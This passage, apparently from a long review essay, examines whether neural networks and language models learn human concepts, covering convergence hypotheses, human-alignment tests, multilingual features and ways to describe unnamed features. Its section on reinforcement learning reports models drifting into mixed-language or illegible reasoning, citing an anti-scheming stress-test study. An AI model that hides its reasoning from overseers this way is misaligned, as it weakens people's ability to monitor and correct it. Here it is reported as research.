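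Selective reporting is harder to answer. Simon and Zou illustrate missing labels with three of about 61,000 latents across the six layers, and Wulczyn and colleagues followed up one cluster out of 200. Tests on new patients protect against a lucky pick, as they did for the tumour-adipose feature, but they don't show how many other promising features failed. Without that number, nobody can say how often looking inside a model leads to a discovery. The 2026 meta-analysis of tumour–fat contact had too few studies to test for missing negative ones.

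Most of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in it. Google funded part of the Italian study and helped design and analyze it, although its employees on the study had no access to the complete data. The larger studies of direct contact don't rely on Google's network, so they provide some independent support. Goodfire's published results include no comparable support for the Alzheimer's claim.

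Goodfire mainly answers doubts about novelty by arguing that looking inside a model helps researchers choose what to test, which it calls "hypothesis triage". Anyone with the blood data could have tried fragment length, but they could also have tried many other properties, and Goodfire's own researchers had expected methylation to matter most. A fair test of this claim would take hypotheses from a model's internals and hypotheses that experts or ordinary statistics produce from the same data, and compare how many of each hold up in new patients. The headline study made a similar comparison for text, and the autoencoder did better.

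## Do separate networks and people arrive at the same concepts?

Pathologists or database curators had also found the best-confirmed discoveries from medical and biological networks. This may be because good learners tend to end up with the same concepts, since they all study the same world. If so, people should be able to learn most unnamed features. The two main arguments for this view are based on how physical systems pass on information and on similarities between trained networks. Comparisons between networks and people give it less support.

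### Information that survives at a distance

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he claims that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than a full description captures the information relevant far away. He also claims that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people typically use.

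Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, explain the idea with a rotating gear. If a patch of metal 2 cm from the axis moves at 6 cm per second, the gear turns at 6/2 = 3 radians per second. A patch 5 cm from the axis moves at 15 cm per second, which also works out to 3 radians per second. Any patch of the gear is therefore enough to work out how fast it rotates. Nobody can work out the jitter of a single atom from another patch, and that jitter has no predictable effect on the machine that the gear drives.

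Noise explains why so little information survives. Suppose two yes-or-no facts pass along a chain of neighbouring parts, and each step copies the first fact perfectly but flips the second with a probability of 10%. After 20 steps the first fact is still certain, while the second is right only 50.6% of the time. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" generalises this. Along a chain X₀, X₁, X₂, … in which each part depends only on the one before, the information I that later parts carry about the first can only shrink:

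$$I(X_0;X_1) \ge I(X_0;X_2) \ge I(X_0;X_3) \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Since the amount of information can't fall below zero, its decline must level off, and what is left then travels on almost without loss. A distant learner can only learn about what is left. For example, a mouse fleeing a cat needs the cat's position and direction, not the movement of each hair.

Chan, Lang and Jenner separate several claims that the natural abstraction hypothesis combines. Learners may draw on a common pool of abstractions even if some can't learn all of it, so an AI system could use natural abstractions that people don't understand. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that people already use the whole pool. It therefore allows for unnamed features, even some too complex for a human brain.

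The theory also doesn't show that the pool consists of distinct concepts. You can read a gear's speed and temperature from any patch of it, but you can read any mixture of the two just as easily, such as 0.3 times the speed plus 0.7 times the temperature. Being readable everywhere therefore doesn't make speed and temperature better concepts than the mixture. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the results describe which information survives but not how a learner would represent it. They also found that several of the proofs were only sketches, and Wentworth told them that one he had hoped to rely on was wrong.

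Experimental results are mixed. Different image networks often learn similar neurons and circuits, but some features appear in only one network. In a study of tasks similar to modular addition, networks with the same design and the same order of training data still learned different representations. Few people work on these questions, and *Natural abstractions*, an online overview, estimates the total effort as equivalent to one to ten full-time researchers.

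### Which items are near each other

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Here, the shadows are data such as photographs and captions.

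The entries of two networks' activations don't correspond, so we can't compare them one by one. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network places close together. They give pictures to a vision network and the matching captions to a language model, find each item's k nearest neighbours in both activation spaces, and calculate the fraction of neighbours the two sets share. The average over all items is the alignment score. Here is an invented example with four items and k = 1.

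| Item | Nearest picture | Nearest caption | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf | Sledge | 0 |
| Wolf | Husky | Husky | 1 |
| Sledge | Bicycle | Husky | 0 |
| Bicycle | Sledge | Sledge | 1 |

The score is 2/4 = 0.5. Each item has only three possible neighbours, so two unrelated networks would score about 0.33. The vision network places the husky with an animal that looks like it, while the language model places it with the thing it pulls.

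Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. They also compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with k = 10. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, even though they had trained only on text. But the highest score was 0.16, where chance gives about 0.01 and perfect agreement gives 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

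Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised case, in which a network learns to make the inner product of two observations' activations match how often the observations occur together:

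$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

If a and b each occur 10% of the time and occur together 4% of the time, the first term is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.39. If they occur together 1% of the time, as unrelated events would, the term is 0. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, pictures would occur together as often as their captions do, so both networks would learn the same similarities.

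Real pictures and captions don't match this neatly. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, for a common way of training without labels, the solutions for two kinds of data are the same up to a rotation if both kinds show the same world and their training pairs link the same states of it. These conditions are demanding, which may be why language and vision networks align only partly.

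### Re-tests that correct for chance and size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can appear similar by chance. Some similarity measures rise with the number of entries in the activations, even when those entries are random numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, and the best of 768 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 50.

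To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then recalculated the score many times, repeating the search for the best layers each time. They set the new zero at the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.2, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one widely used measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. They conclude that better networks agree more about which items are close together, but not about how far apart items are.

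Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision networks and language models agree closely even about neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. When they increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision network's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks both trained on images, or both on text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. In their example of a photograph of a car, the vision network searches a large collection and finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

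The agreement between image and text networks therefore seems to cover broad categories but not finer distinctions. The overlap stays stable if k grows with the collection to always cover the nearest 1% of items. Longer captions stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

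But the trend may depend on the captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found a correlation of 0.46 between ability and alignment on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. The correlation was 0.66 on detailed captions written by people, and still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Overlap between vision and language networks on good captions was above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. These tests used 1,024 pictures at a time, so they don't answer the objection about fine distinctions.

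Experiments that intervene on networks give evidence that separate networks arrive at similar concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used the Jacobian lens to give each word a direction in several networks. They fitted a rotation on 1,446 words to map one network's directions onto another's, then tested it on other words. In a language model trained only on text, they subtracted the "dog" direction from the "elephant" direction. They rotated the result and added it to the activations of a model that answers questions about pictures. When shown a photograph of a dog, that model answered "elephant".

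The second model had trained on pictures paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test on 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Rotated directions again raised the score of the intended class above almost all the others. But the classifiers had learned categories that people chose, and the method compares only English words and class names. The results show that networks arrange many named concepts similarly, but the method doesn't test whether they share any unnamed ones.

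### Finding the odd one out

Networks also agree with people in some ways. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained for other purposes judged visual similarity much as people do. They also mapped colours by how often the colours occur together in photographs, and the map roughly matched human colour perception.

In a more detailed test, people see photographs of three objects and pick the odd one out. A network can take the same test if researchers calculate the inner product of each pair of activations and count the object outside the highest-scoring pair as the odd one out. Suppose a network's activations have one entry for "round" and one for "edible", and are (2, 2) for an orange, (3, 0) for a ball and (0, 2) for a banana. The inner products are 6 for the orange and ball, 4 for the orange and banana, and 0 for the ball and banana, so the banana is the odd one out. If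 "edible" counted double, the orange and banana would score 8 and the ball would be the odd one out. Two learners can therefore have the same features and still disagree because they weight them differently.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, compared many vision networks with people on tasks like this. A network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it agreed with people, but its training data and objective mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well, but not sports equipment or objects related to royalty. Larger networks may therefore become more like each other without becoming more like people.

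In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the activations of an image classifier to simulate millions of odd-one-out choices, then found a small set of dimensions that could reproduce them. They did the same with choices made by people. Both sets included visual dimensions, such as colour or texture, and dimensions based on meaning, such as being an animal. The network's choices depended mainly on the visual dimensions, while people's depended more on meaning.

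The network's dimensions also looked easy to interpret on their own. The researchers found substantial differences in what seemed to be the same concept only when they compared these dimensions directly with the human ones. A label based on the strongest examples can hide such a mismatch, as it can for an autoencoder's latents.

Training can reduce the gap between networks and people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a "teacher" network to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to adjust other vision networks. The adjusted networks agreed better with people on everything from fine distinctions to broad categories, and were also more accurate on various other tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of images. This suggests that the networks already had much of the information people use, or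 could easily learn it, but organised it differently. Ordinary training had not produced the human organisation, even though that organisation turned out to be useful.

### Images that match only for the network

The odd-one-out test uses ordinary photographs, which people and networks may sort alike for different reasons. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with model metamers. A model metamer is an image that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same activation at a chosen layer of a network. The term comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people.

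Different images can produce the same activation in a network. For example, a layer that only adds up the brightness of two pixels gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (0, 4), so no later layer can distinguish the two images. To make a metamer, the researchers start from noise and repeatedly adjust it until its activation matches that of, say, a photograph of a dog. If the network ignored only details that people also ignore, people should still see a dog.

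People often could not recognise metamers made from late layers, and the same was true of sounds made from hearing networks. Some changes to the networks made metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the difference between people and networks. This is strong evidence that a network's concept of "dog" differs from the human one, even if the two agree on nearly every real photograph. It is weaker evidence about how the network handles ordinary images, since metamers can look very different from anything in its training data.

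Metamers are also evidence against convergence between networks. Metamers made for one network that people found hard to recognise also tended to be hard for other networks, so part of what each network ignores is peculiar to it. By contrast, several kinds of classifier seem to share non-robust features.

### What similar geometry leaves out

An alignment score averages over many features, so it can be high even if the networks differ in most of them. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions contained most of the agreement between vision networks and language models, whose activations had between 1,536 and 5,120 entries. The score would hardly depend on whether the remaining dimensions held shared features, different ones or noise. Those dimensions can still matter to the output, as the J-space does in a language model despite its small share of the variance.

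Two networks can also have identical geometry and use it differently. For example, two bird classifiers might both record whether a photograph shows sky and whether the animal has a beak, but one answers according to the sky and the other according to the beak. Their nearest neighbours would match perfectly. A similarity score, like a probe, doesn't test Freiesleben's requirement that the network use the concept. Koepke and colleagues also cite studies of the reverse case, in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match.

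A concept that several networks share need not be a human one. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) studied combinations of inputs that affect a network's output only when all the parts are present. In one network that classified three-dimensional shapes, a light, a front wheel and a middle frame together consistently raised the score for "motorbike". People know all three parts but have no word for that combination. Li and Zhang found that networks usually reuse such combinations across different inputs, but that they only partly match human intuition.

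Networks may also resemble each other because of how people build them. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that run well on the available hardware. They also limit their argument to systems that have to do many things well. A network built for one purpose, such as predicting protein structure, may find shortcuts useful only for that purpose. So the hypothesis gives little reason to expect familiar concepts in specialised scientific networks, which are among those researchers most hope to learn from.

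## Does training on human text give a language model human concepts?

We have more reason to expect human concepts in a language model than in a network trained on proteins or photographs, because people wrote nearly all the text it learns from. The strongest version of this idea is that predicting human text forces a model to acquire human concepts. Some of the premises behind that claim are much safer than others.

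### The argument and its premises

People use concepts to decide what to write, so tracking those concepts can help a language model predict their text. During its main training, the model predicts each next token, and its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right token. Suppose a story mentions that Anna lent Ben £20 and, three pages later, that Ben finally paid her "back". A model that has kept track of the debt might give "back" a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. A model that uses only which words tend to follow "paid her" might give it 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. Training reduces the loss over trillions of tokens, so it favours models that track debts.

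The argument that it does depends on three assumptions: text reflects the concepts of the people who wrote it, a good predictor of text must track the effects of those concepts, and tracking the effects requires having the concepts. If all three are true, the model has human concepts, but it could also have others. To conclude that it has *only* human concepts, we must also assume that prediction requires no others.

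| Objection | Premise it attacks | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards the right token, not a shared meaning | Tracking a concept's effects requires having the concept | The model may use something that only overlaps with the human concept |
| One model covers many people and languages | Text carries one set of human concepts | The model may blend concepts in a way that suits no single person |
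| A predictor needs bookkeeping that no writer needs | Prediction requires only human concepts | The model has extra features, perhaps without names |
| Writers leave out what their readers know | Text carries the writers' concepts | Some human concepts are missing or incomplete |

The first objection is that training corrects a model's concepts only when they lead to poor predictions. If someone uses "debt" oddly, other people misunderstand and say so, but training penalizes two different ideas of debt equally if they give the same probabilities.

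To take invented numbers, after "she had a biscuit with her", a British writer might write "tea" next 30% of the time and an American 5%. If the model considers the two equally likely, its best prediction for "tea" is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5%. If the word "colour" earlier in the text raises the chance that the writer is British to 90%, the best prediction becomes 27.5%. The model therefore benefits from estimating where the writer comes from, which the writer never has to do. It might also learn a compromise concept of "biscuit" that neither writer uses.

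Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve for counting characters is a documented example of bookkeeping. The fourth objection differs from the others because it predicts gaps in what the model knows rather than unnamed features.

### How closely do the categories match?

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how typical various things were of a category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used three of these studies, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, to test more than 40 language models. The tests required each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

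They sorted the embeddings into groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for a set number of tight clusters, then compared the groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.45 with embeddings from their input layers and about 0.55 with those from their best layers. BERT, a model with 340 million weights that learned by filling in missing words, reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger. Even Word2Vec and GloVe, which predate modern language models, did about as well. Broad human categories therefore seem easy to recover from the contexts in which words appear, which supports the premise that text carries them.

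Typicality was harder to find in the embeddings. Shani and colleagues measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin", was to that of its category, such as "bird". The rank correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models designed to write text. The input layers matched people's ratings better than the layers that separated the categories best.

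The study's most striking claim is that models compress categories more tightly than people do. It scores a set of groups C by this formula, in which a lower score is more efficient:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|c|\log_2|c|\Big) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2$$

Here |X| is the number of items, |c| the number in group c, eᵢ an item's embedding and ē_c the group's average embedding. The first part counts the bits needed to record which group an item belongs to. The second measures how spread out each group is. For example, suppose a model places robin at 1, sparrow at 2, penguin at 6 and trout at 7 along a line.

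| Grouping | Bits | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: robin, sparrow, penguin / trout | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |
| k-means: robin, sparrow / penguin, trout | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The models' groups scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups that Shani and colleagues tried. They concluded that models favour statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories that help them reason flexibly. But the example shows why the comparison favours the models. The distances come from the models' embeddings, not from the psychologists' ratings, and k-means looks for groups that are tight by that same measure. It is therefore almost bound to beat any grouping of the same number that people chose for other reasons. The score also didn't predict how well models did on a standard exam. The weak match with typicality is better evidence of a difference, though it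 concerns only one way of reading an embedding, and a model could store typicality in some other form.

Asking models for judgements gives a more human-looking result. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgements about triplets drawn from 1,854 objects. The judgements came from language models, some of which could also process images. Sixty-six dimensions were enough to describe the similarities between the objects. People could interpret these dimensions, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. The dimensions also aligned with activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, scenes and faces. Du and colleagues say that the models' representations are not identical to human ones but share fundamental similarities with them.

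This result is compatible with the weak typicality scores. Human text is full of comparisons between objects, so a model that predicts it well should be able to answer as a person would, whatever features it uses. A dimension fitted to those answers can't reveal a feature that never affects them.

The gaps in what language models learn from text appear where writers leave things out. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini agreed with individual people's ratings of words as well as people agreed with each other. The models rated about 4,442 words on scales that thousands of people had already used. Some scales measured qualities such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how far people experience a thing through a sense, such as smelling a flower, or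 through movements of part of the body.

| Scales | Cases where the model showed no shortfall |
|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and similar (7 scales, 4 models) | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6 scales, 4 models) | 4 of 24 |
| Movement (5 scales, 4 models) | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. Models that had also learned from images matched people better on scales related to vision, so the gap depends partly on the training data. Xu and colleagues point out that people born blind can have rich colour concepts, so language can replace some experience. In these tests, language was the poorest substitute for experience of movement, perhaps because people seldom describe which muscles they use to pick a flower.

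### The same concept in different languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features near the input and output were specific to a language, but many in the middle layers were the same for all three. One would expect separate features for "small", *petit* and 小 if the model represented only patterns of words. When the researchers replaced the feature for "opposite" with one for "synonym", or "small" with "hot", the answer changed accordingly in each language. Anthropic describes this as "a degree of conceptual universality".

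Other research asked whether the shared features are English ones, with the model translating everything into English first. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports conflicting results. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested the idea by training models on different proportions of English. Shared representations emerged even when no language dominated, so they don't require mostly English text. Changing a small set of features in the final layers was enough to switch the language of the output.

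Similar features aren't always interchangeable, however. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared how models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families process the same mathematical problems in different languages. The study trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another to bring the languages' latents closer together. The second gave higher similarity scores at nearly every layer. The study then inserted the values of shared latents from one language while the model processed another, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Higher similarity did not consistently make the latents more interchangeable. Models also make more errors outside English, which is hard to explain if all languages use exactly the same features.

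Features shared across languages are good evidence that a model's concepts go beyond particular words, but they do not show that those concepts exactly match any speaker's. French, for example, divides "know" into *savoir*, for facts and skills, and *connaître*, for people and places. Hypothetically, a model trained on both languages could combine part of each French verb's meaning into one feature that neither language has a word for.

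### Learning a category before its members

A model that learns only from tokens might be expected to memorise how individual words behave before it generalises. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this order on verbs in GPT-2 small, using 450 saved versions from its training. "Give" and "go" can both come before "to the", but "give to the" needs a recipient, such as "public", and "go to the" needs a place, such as "airport". For each verb, the researchers averaged the model's next-word predictions over many real sentences. They then measured how much these averages differed between any two verbs, with 0 meaning identical.

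The model's predictions for giving verbs and motion verbs began to differ about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within each class did. For another pair of classes, with verbs such as "speak" and "spray", the two changes started together. The model never learned the individual verbs first. A simple comparison model, which counted the words that occurred with each verb, showed differences between individual verbs first. A second experiment found that GPT-2 also learned other grammatical patterns for whole classes of words at once.

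The model was trained only on tokens, so this result counts against the idea that prediction yields only word patterns. Linguists already had names for the classes, so prediction also led to a human concept that no one had supplied. The evidence comes from one small model, though the pattern was the same in three training runs.

Invented languages test whether a model can use a concept that probably did not appear in its training text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, 2026) described fictional languages in English and asked models to write in them without examples. The rules combined rare or unknown features, so the most familiar word sequences were often wrong. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without written reasoning, collecting 50 outputs from each for every rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed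 most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The outputs of Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, shifted less toward the rules.

These results are early, and Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that such abstraction exists, not that the models understand as people do. The experiment shows that models can build a new concept from words. It provides no evidence about unnamed features, because each rule was defined by an English description and so had to be a concept that words can express.

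### Are language models alien?

Linguists have argued about a related question, whether language models process language so differently from people that we can learn nothing about people from them. The debate started with *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025), which argued that the models can help answer basic questions about linguistic structure and learning. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* invited commentaries, and some were hostile.

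*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) calls the models useless for linguistics. In the researchers' view, the human mind builds sentences as nested structures, while a language model calculates probabilities over strings of words. They also discuss "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language uses. One such rule might put "not" after the third word of every sentence, whatever its structure. They argue that children can't acquire such rules the way they acquire a native language, whereas language models learned backwards English about as well as ordinary English in two studies they cite.

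Bowers and Mitchell (2025) reviewed the experiments in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. The hardest languages for models had randomly shuffled words, which leaves nothing to learn, or a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length. Several others were nearly as easy as English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who co-wrote the main study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that every impossible variant in that study was harder for the model than English. Both descriptions can be true, because the disagreement is partly about how large a difference should count.

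Both sides also cite the same brain-scanning experiment. Futrell and Mahowald note that participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues stress that a brain network including Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. People can evidently learn such rules as a puzzle, perhaps without the system they use for real languages.

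The experiments show that a network can learn rules that no human language uses, so it could also learn distinctions that no human language marks. But the researchers had to create special text to teach those rules. The experiments don't show that ordinary text, which contains no such rules, teaches a model anything equally foreign.

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, makes a better objection because he accepts that the models work. He imagines two aliens who read almost everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect their brains to use the same mechanisms as human brains. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey in water, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik adds that language consists of several distinct problems, which gives learners more room to differ than a single hard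 problem would.

Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence, because they think people process grammar and meaning together. They also cite experiments in which changing a model's activations revealed structures that linguists had already described. They argue that we could learn about people from the models even if the mechanisms differ, just as dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark they could take apart. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) objects to judging the models by how well they fit one theory of language.

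Resnik is right that fluent text doesn't establish a human mechanism, but a different mechanism can still be useful and comprehensible, as Futrell and Mahowald argue. Biologists can explain echolocation and electric sensing, though both are foreign to us. Neither side presents an alien concept in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, which is one that nobody can translate. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that a linguistic category may be like a belief, which helps predict what someone will do even if nothing in the brain neatly corresponds to it. If so, human words could describe a model's behaviour well even if few of its individual features had names.

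### When training rewards only the answer

Developers now train many language models further with reinforcement learning. In one common form, the model writes some reasoning z and an answer a, and a program rewards only a correct answer. Training then tries to maximise the average reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,a}\,[R(a)]$$

The reward R doesn't depend directly on the reasoning z. Text prediction penalises any departure from how people write, but under this rule, reasoning in English, a mixture of languages or private shorthand gets the same reward if it leads to the same answers. Unless developers add a reward for readable reasoning, the model favours human language only because it starts from training on human text.

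The Chinese company DeepSeek reported such drift in its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*. A model rewarded for correct answers and for following a required format produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the next version, and reported a slight loss of performance. Later that year, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a paper by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in unusual ways in its reasoning.

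In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) studied 14 reasoning models. Most wrote some reasoning that people and other models could not follow, then gave readable answers. When Jose made a model answer from only the readable parts, its accuracy fell by about half, so the unreadable parts seem to have helped. But when a model tried the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more or less likely to be right.

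Odd wording in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the model has concepts people lack. An odd word may be shorthand for something familiar, or a habit that doesn't affect the answer. It could also mark a distinction that people don't make. Researchers could test this by deleting the word, or replacing it with a plain phrase, and checking whether the answers get worse. If deleting it does no harm, the word is probably filler, and if the phrase works equally well, the phrase is a translation. The word is a candidate for an unnamed concept only if the answers get worse when it is deleted and when it is replaced with any paraphrase. Mixing languages is even weaker evidence, because a model whose middle layers use the same features for English and Chinese could switch between them without any change of concept.

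Readable reasoning doesn't show that a model's concepts are human. A model can write ordinary English while its activations represent a character count as a position along a curve, which never appears in the text. Reinforcement learning could therefore change either the wording or the internal features without changing the other. Finding out which changed requires comparing the model's activations before and after the training.

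### How far "forced" is too strong

Training a model to predict text constrains its outputs, and constrains its concepts only as far as they affect those outputs. Training should therefore bring a model closest to the human concepts that affect a lot of text, such as broad categories of objects or types of verb, and the experiments on both fit this. The effect should be weaker for what people seldom write down, and there is no reason for training to make the features a model uses to keep track of its own computation recognisable to people.

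Training on human text therefore doesn't force a language model to learn human concepts, though it probably does more than encourage it to learn the most common ones. If this account is right, the model's unnamed features should mostly concern the task of prediction, such as estimating who is writing or where a line will end, and less often the world that the writers describe. Nobody has yet sorted a model's unlabelled latents in this way, so this is a conjecture. The account applies best to models that have learned mainly from text, and the argument from human writing gets weaker the more a model's training rewards only its answers.

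## How can a feature be described when no word fits it?

If a language model has bookkeeping features that no writer needs, many of them will lack good labels, and researchers will need other ways to describe them. Researchers have tried showing examples, saying what a feature does, writing a formula, comparing the feature with something familiar and inventing a word. Since 2024 they have also trained language models to read activations and describe them in text.

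### Examples and near misses

To teach a feature by example, a researcher shows inputs in which it is strong, inputs in which it is weak, and near misses, which look similar but lack it. For the high-low frequency detectors, a strong example might be a hummingbird's feathers in front of a blurred garden, and a weak one a knitted sleeve against slightly smoother cloth. A near miss might be the sharp line between two plain painted walls. Without near misses, many learners would conclude that the feature responds to any edge. Learners then sort new, unlabeled inputs. Someone who guesses between two pictures ten times gets nine or more right only about 1% of the time, so even a short test can show that a person has learned something.

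Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) ran a test like this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated one group of neurons, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time when the first pictures were synthetic images, which a program had optimised to maximise the neurons' activation, and 92% of the time when they were ordinary photographs. Synthetic images exaggerate the pattern and leave out the settings where it normally occurs, which may be why people did better with photographs.

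In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann and colleagues gave people the harder task of predicting which of two patches of a photograph would change a neuron's activity more if covered. People were right 60% of the time without example pictures and about 67% with them, whether the examples were synthetic or natural. Examples seem to help people much more with recognising new cases than with working out what in a picture the network responds to.

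Examples fail when people cannot perceive the difference they are meant to show, as with the non-robust patterns in adversarial images. How well they work also depends on what the learner already knows, since a beginner would learn very little from the chess positions that helped grandmasters.

### Causes and effects

A researcher can also describe a feature by what activates it and what it changes. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their circuit tracing showed a feature that became active between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature connected with California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this kind of test as the best available standard for an explanation, because the model's behaviour could have contradicted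 the explanation. A researcher who had never heard of Texas could still have described the feature as whatever leads the model from "Dallas" to "Austin".

However, a list of causes can fit several concepts. Šekrst and Geld imagine an internal state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It could stand for Texas, for those three cities or for large southern cities. Testing prompts that mention a small Texan town or Atlanta would help distinguish these possibilities. The Texas feature also belongs to the transcoder that replaced parts of the model during the analysis, so it need not match any one part of the model.

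### Formulas and neighbours

A formula or a curve gives the most exact description, as it did for the network that added modulo 113 and for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also allows the strictest test, because a researcher can replace the network's values with the formula's and measure how much worse the network performs. But someone has to guess the right quantity first, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks was the position in the line.

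When nobody can guess the quantity, a feature may still have a place among concepts that people know. A researcher can write its direction v as a weighted combination of known directions:

$$v \approx a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots$$

For example, let v be (2, 1, 2), and let two known chess concepts, "space" and "recapture", have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The combination of the two closest to v is twice "space" plus once "recapture", which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 2). The known concepts account for (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 4), or 56%, of the squared length of v. So v could be described as "two parts space, one part recapture, and two parts something else". Schut and colleagues used a graph to describe one AlphaZero concept in this way.

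To test the description, the researcher replaces v with the combination and checks whether it predicts the same new cases and has the same effect on the output. As with the completeness score, the result means little if the list of directions is too long. The "something else" may also be the part that matters, just as the J-space is the part that matters for reasoning in a language model.

### Adding a word to a model

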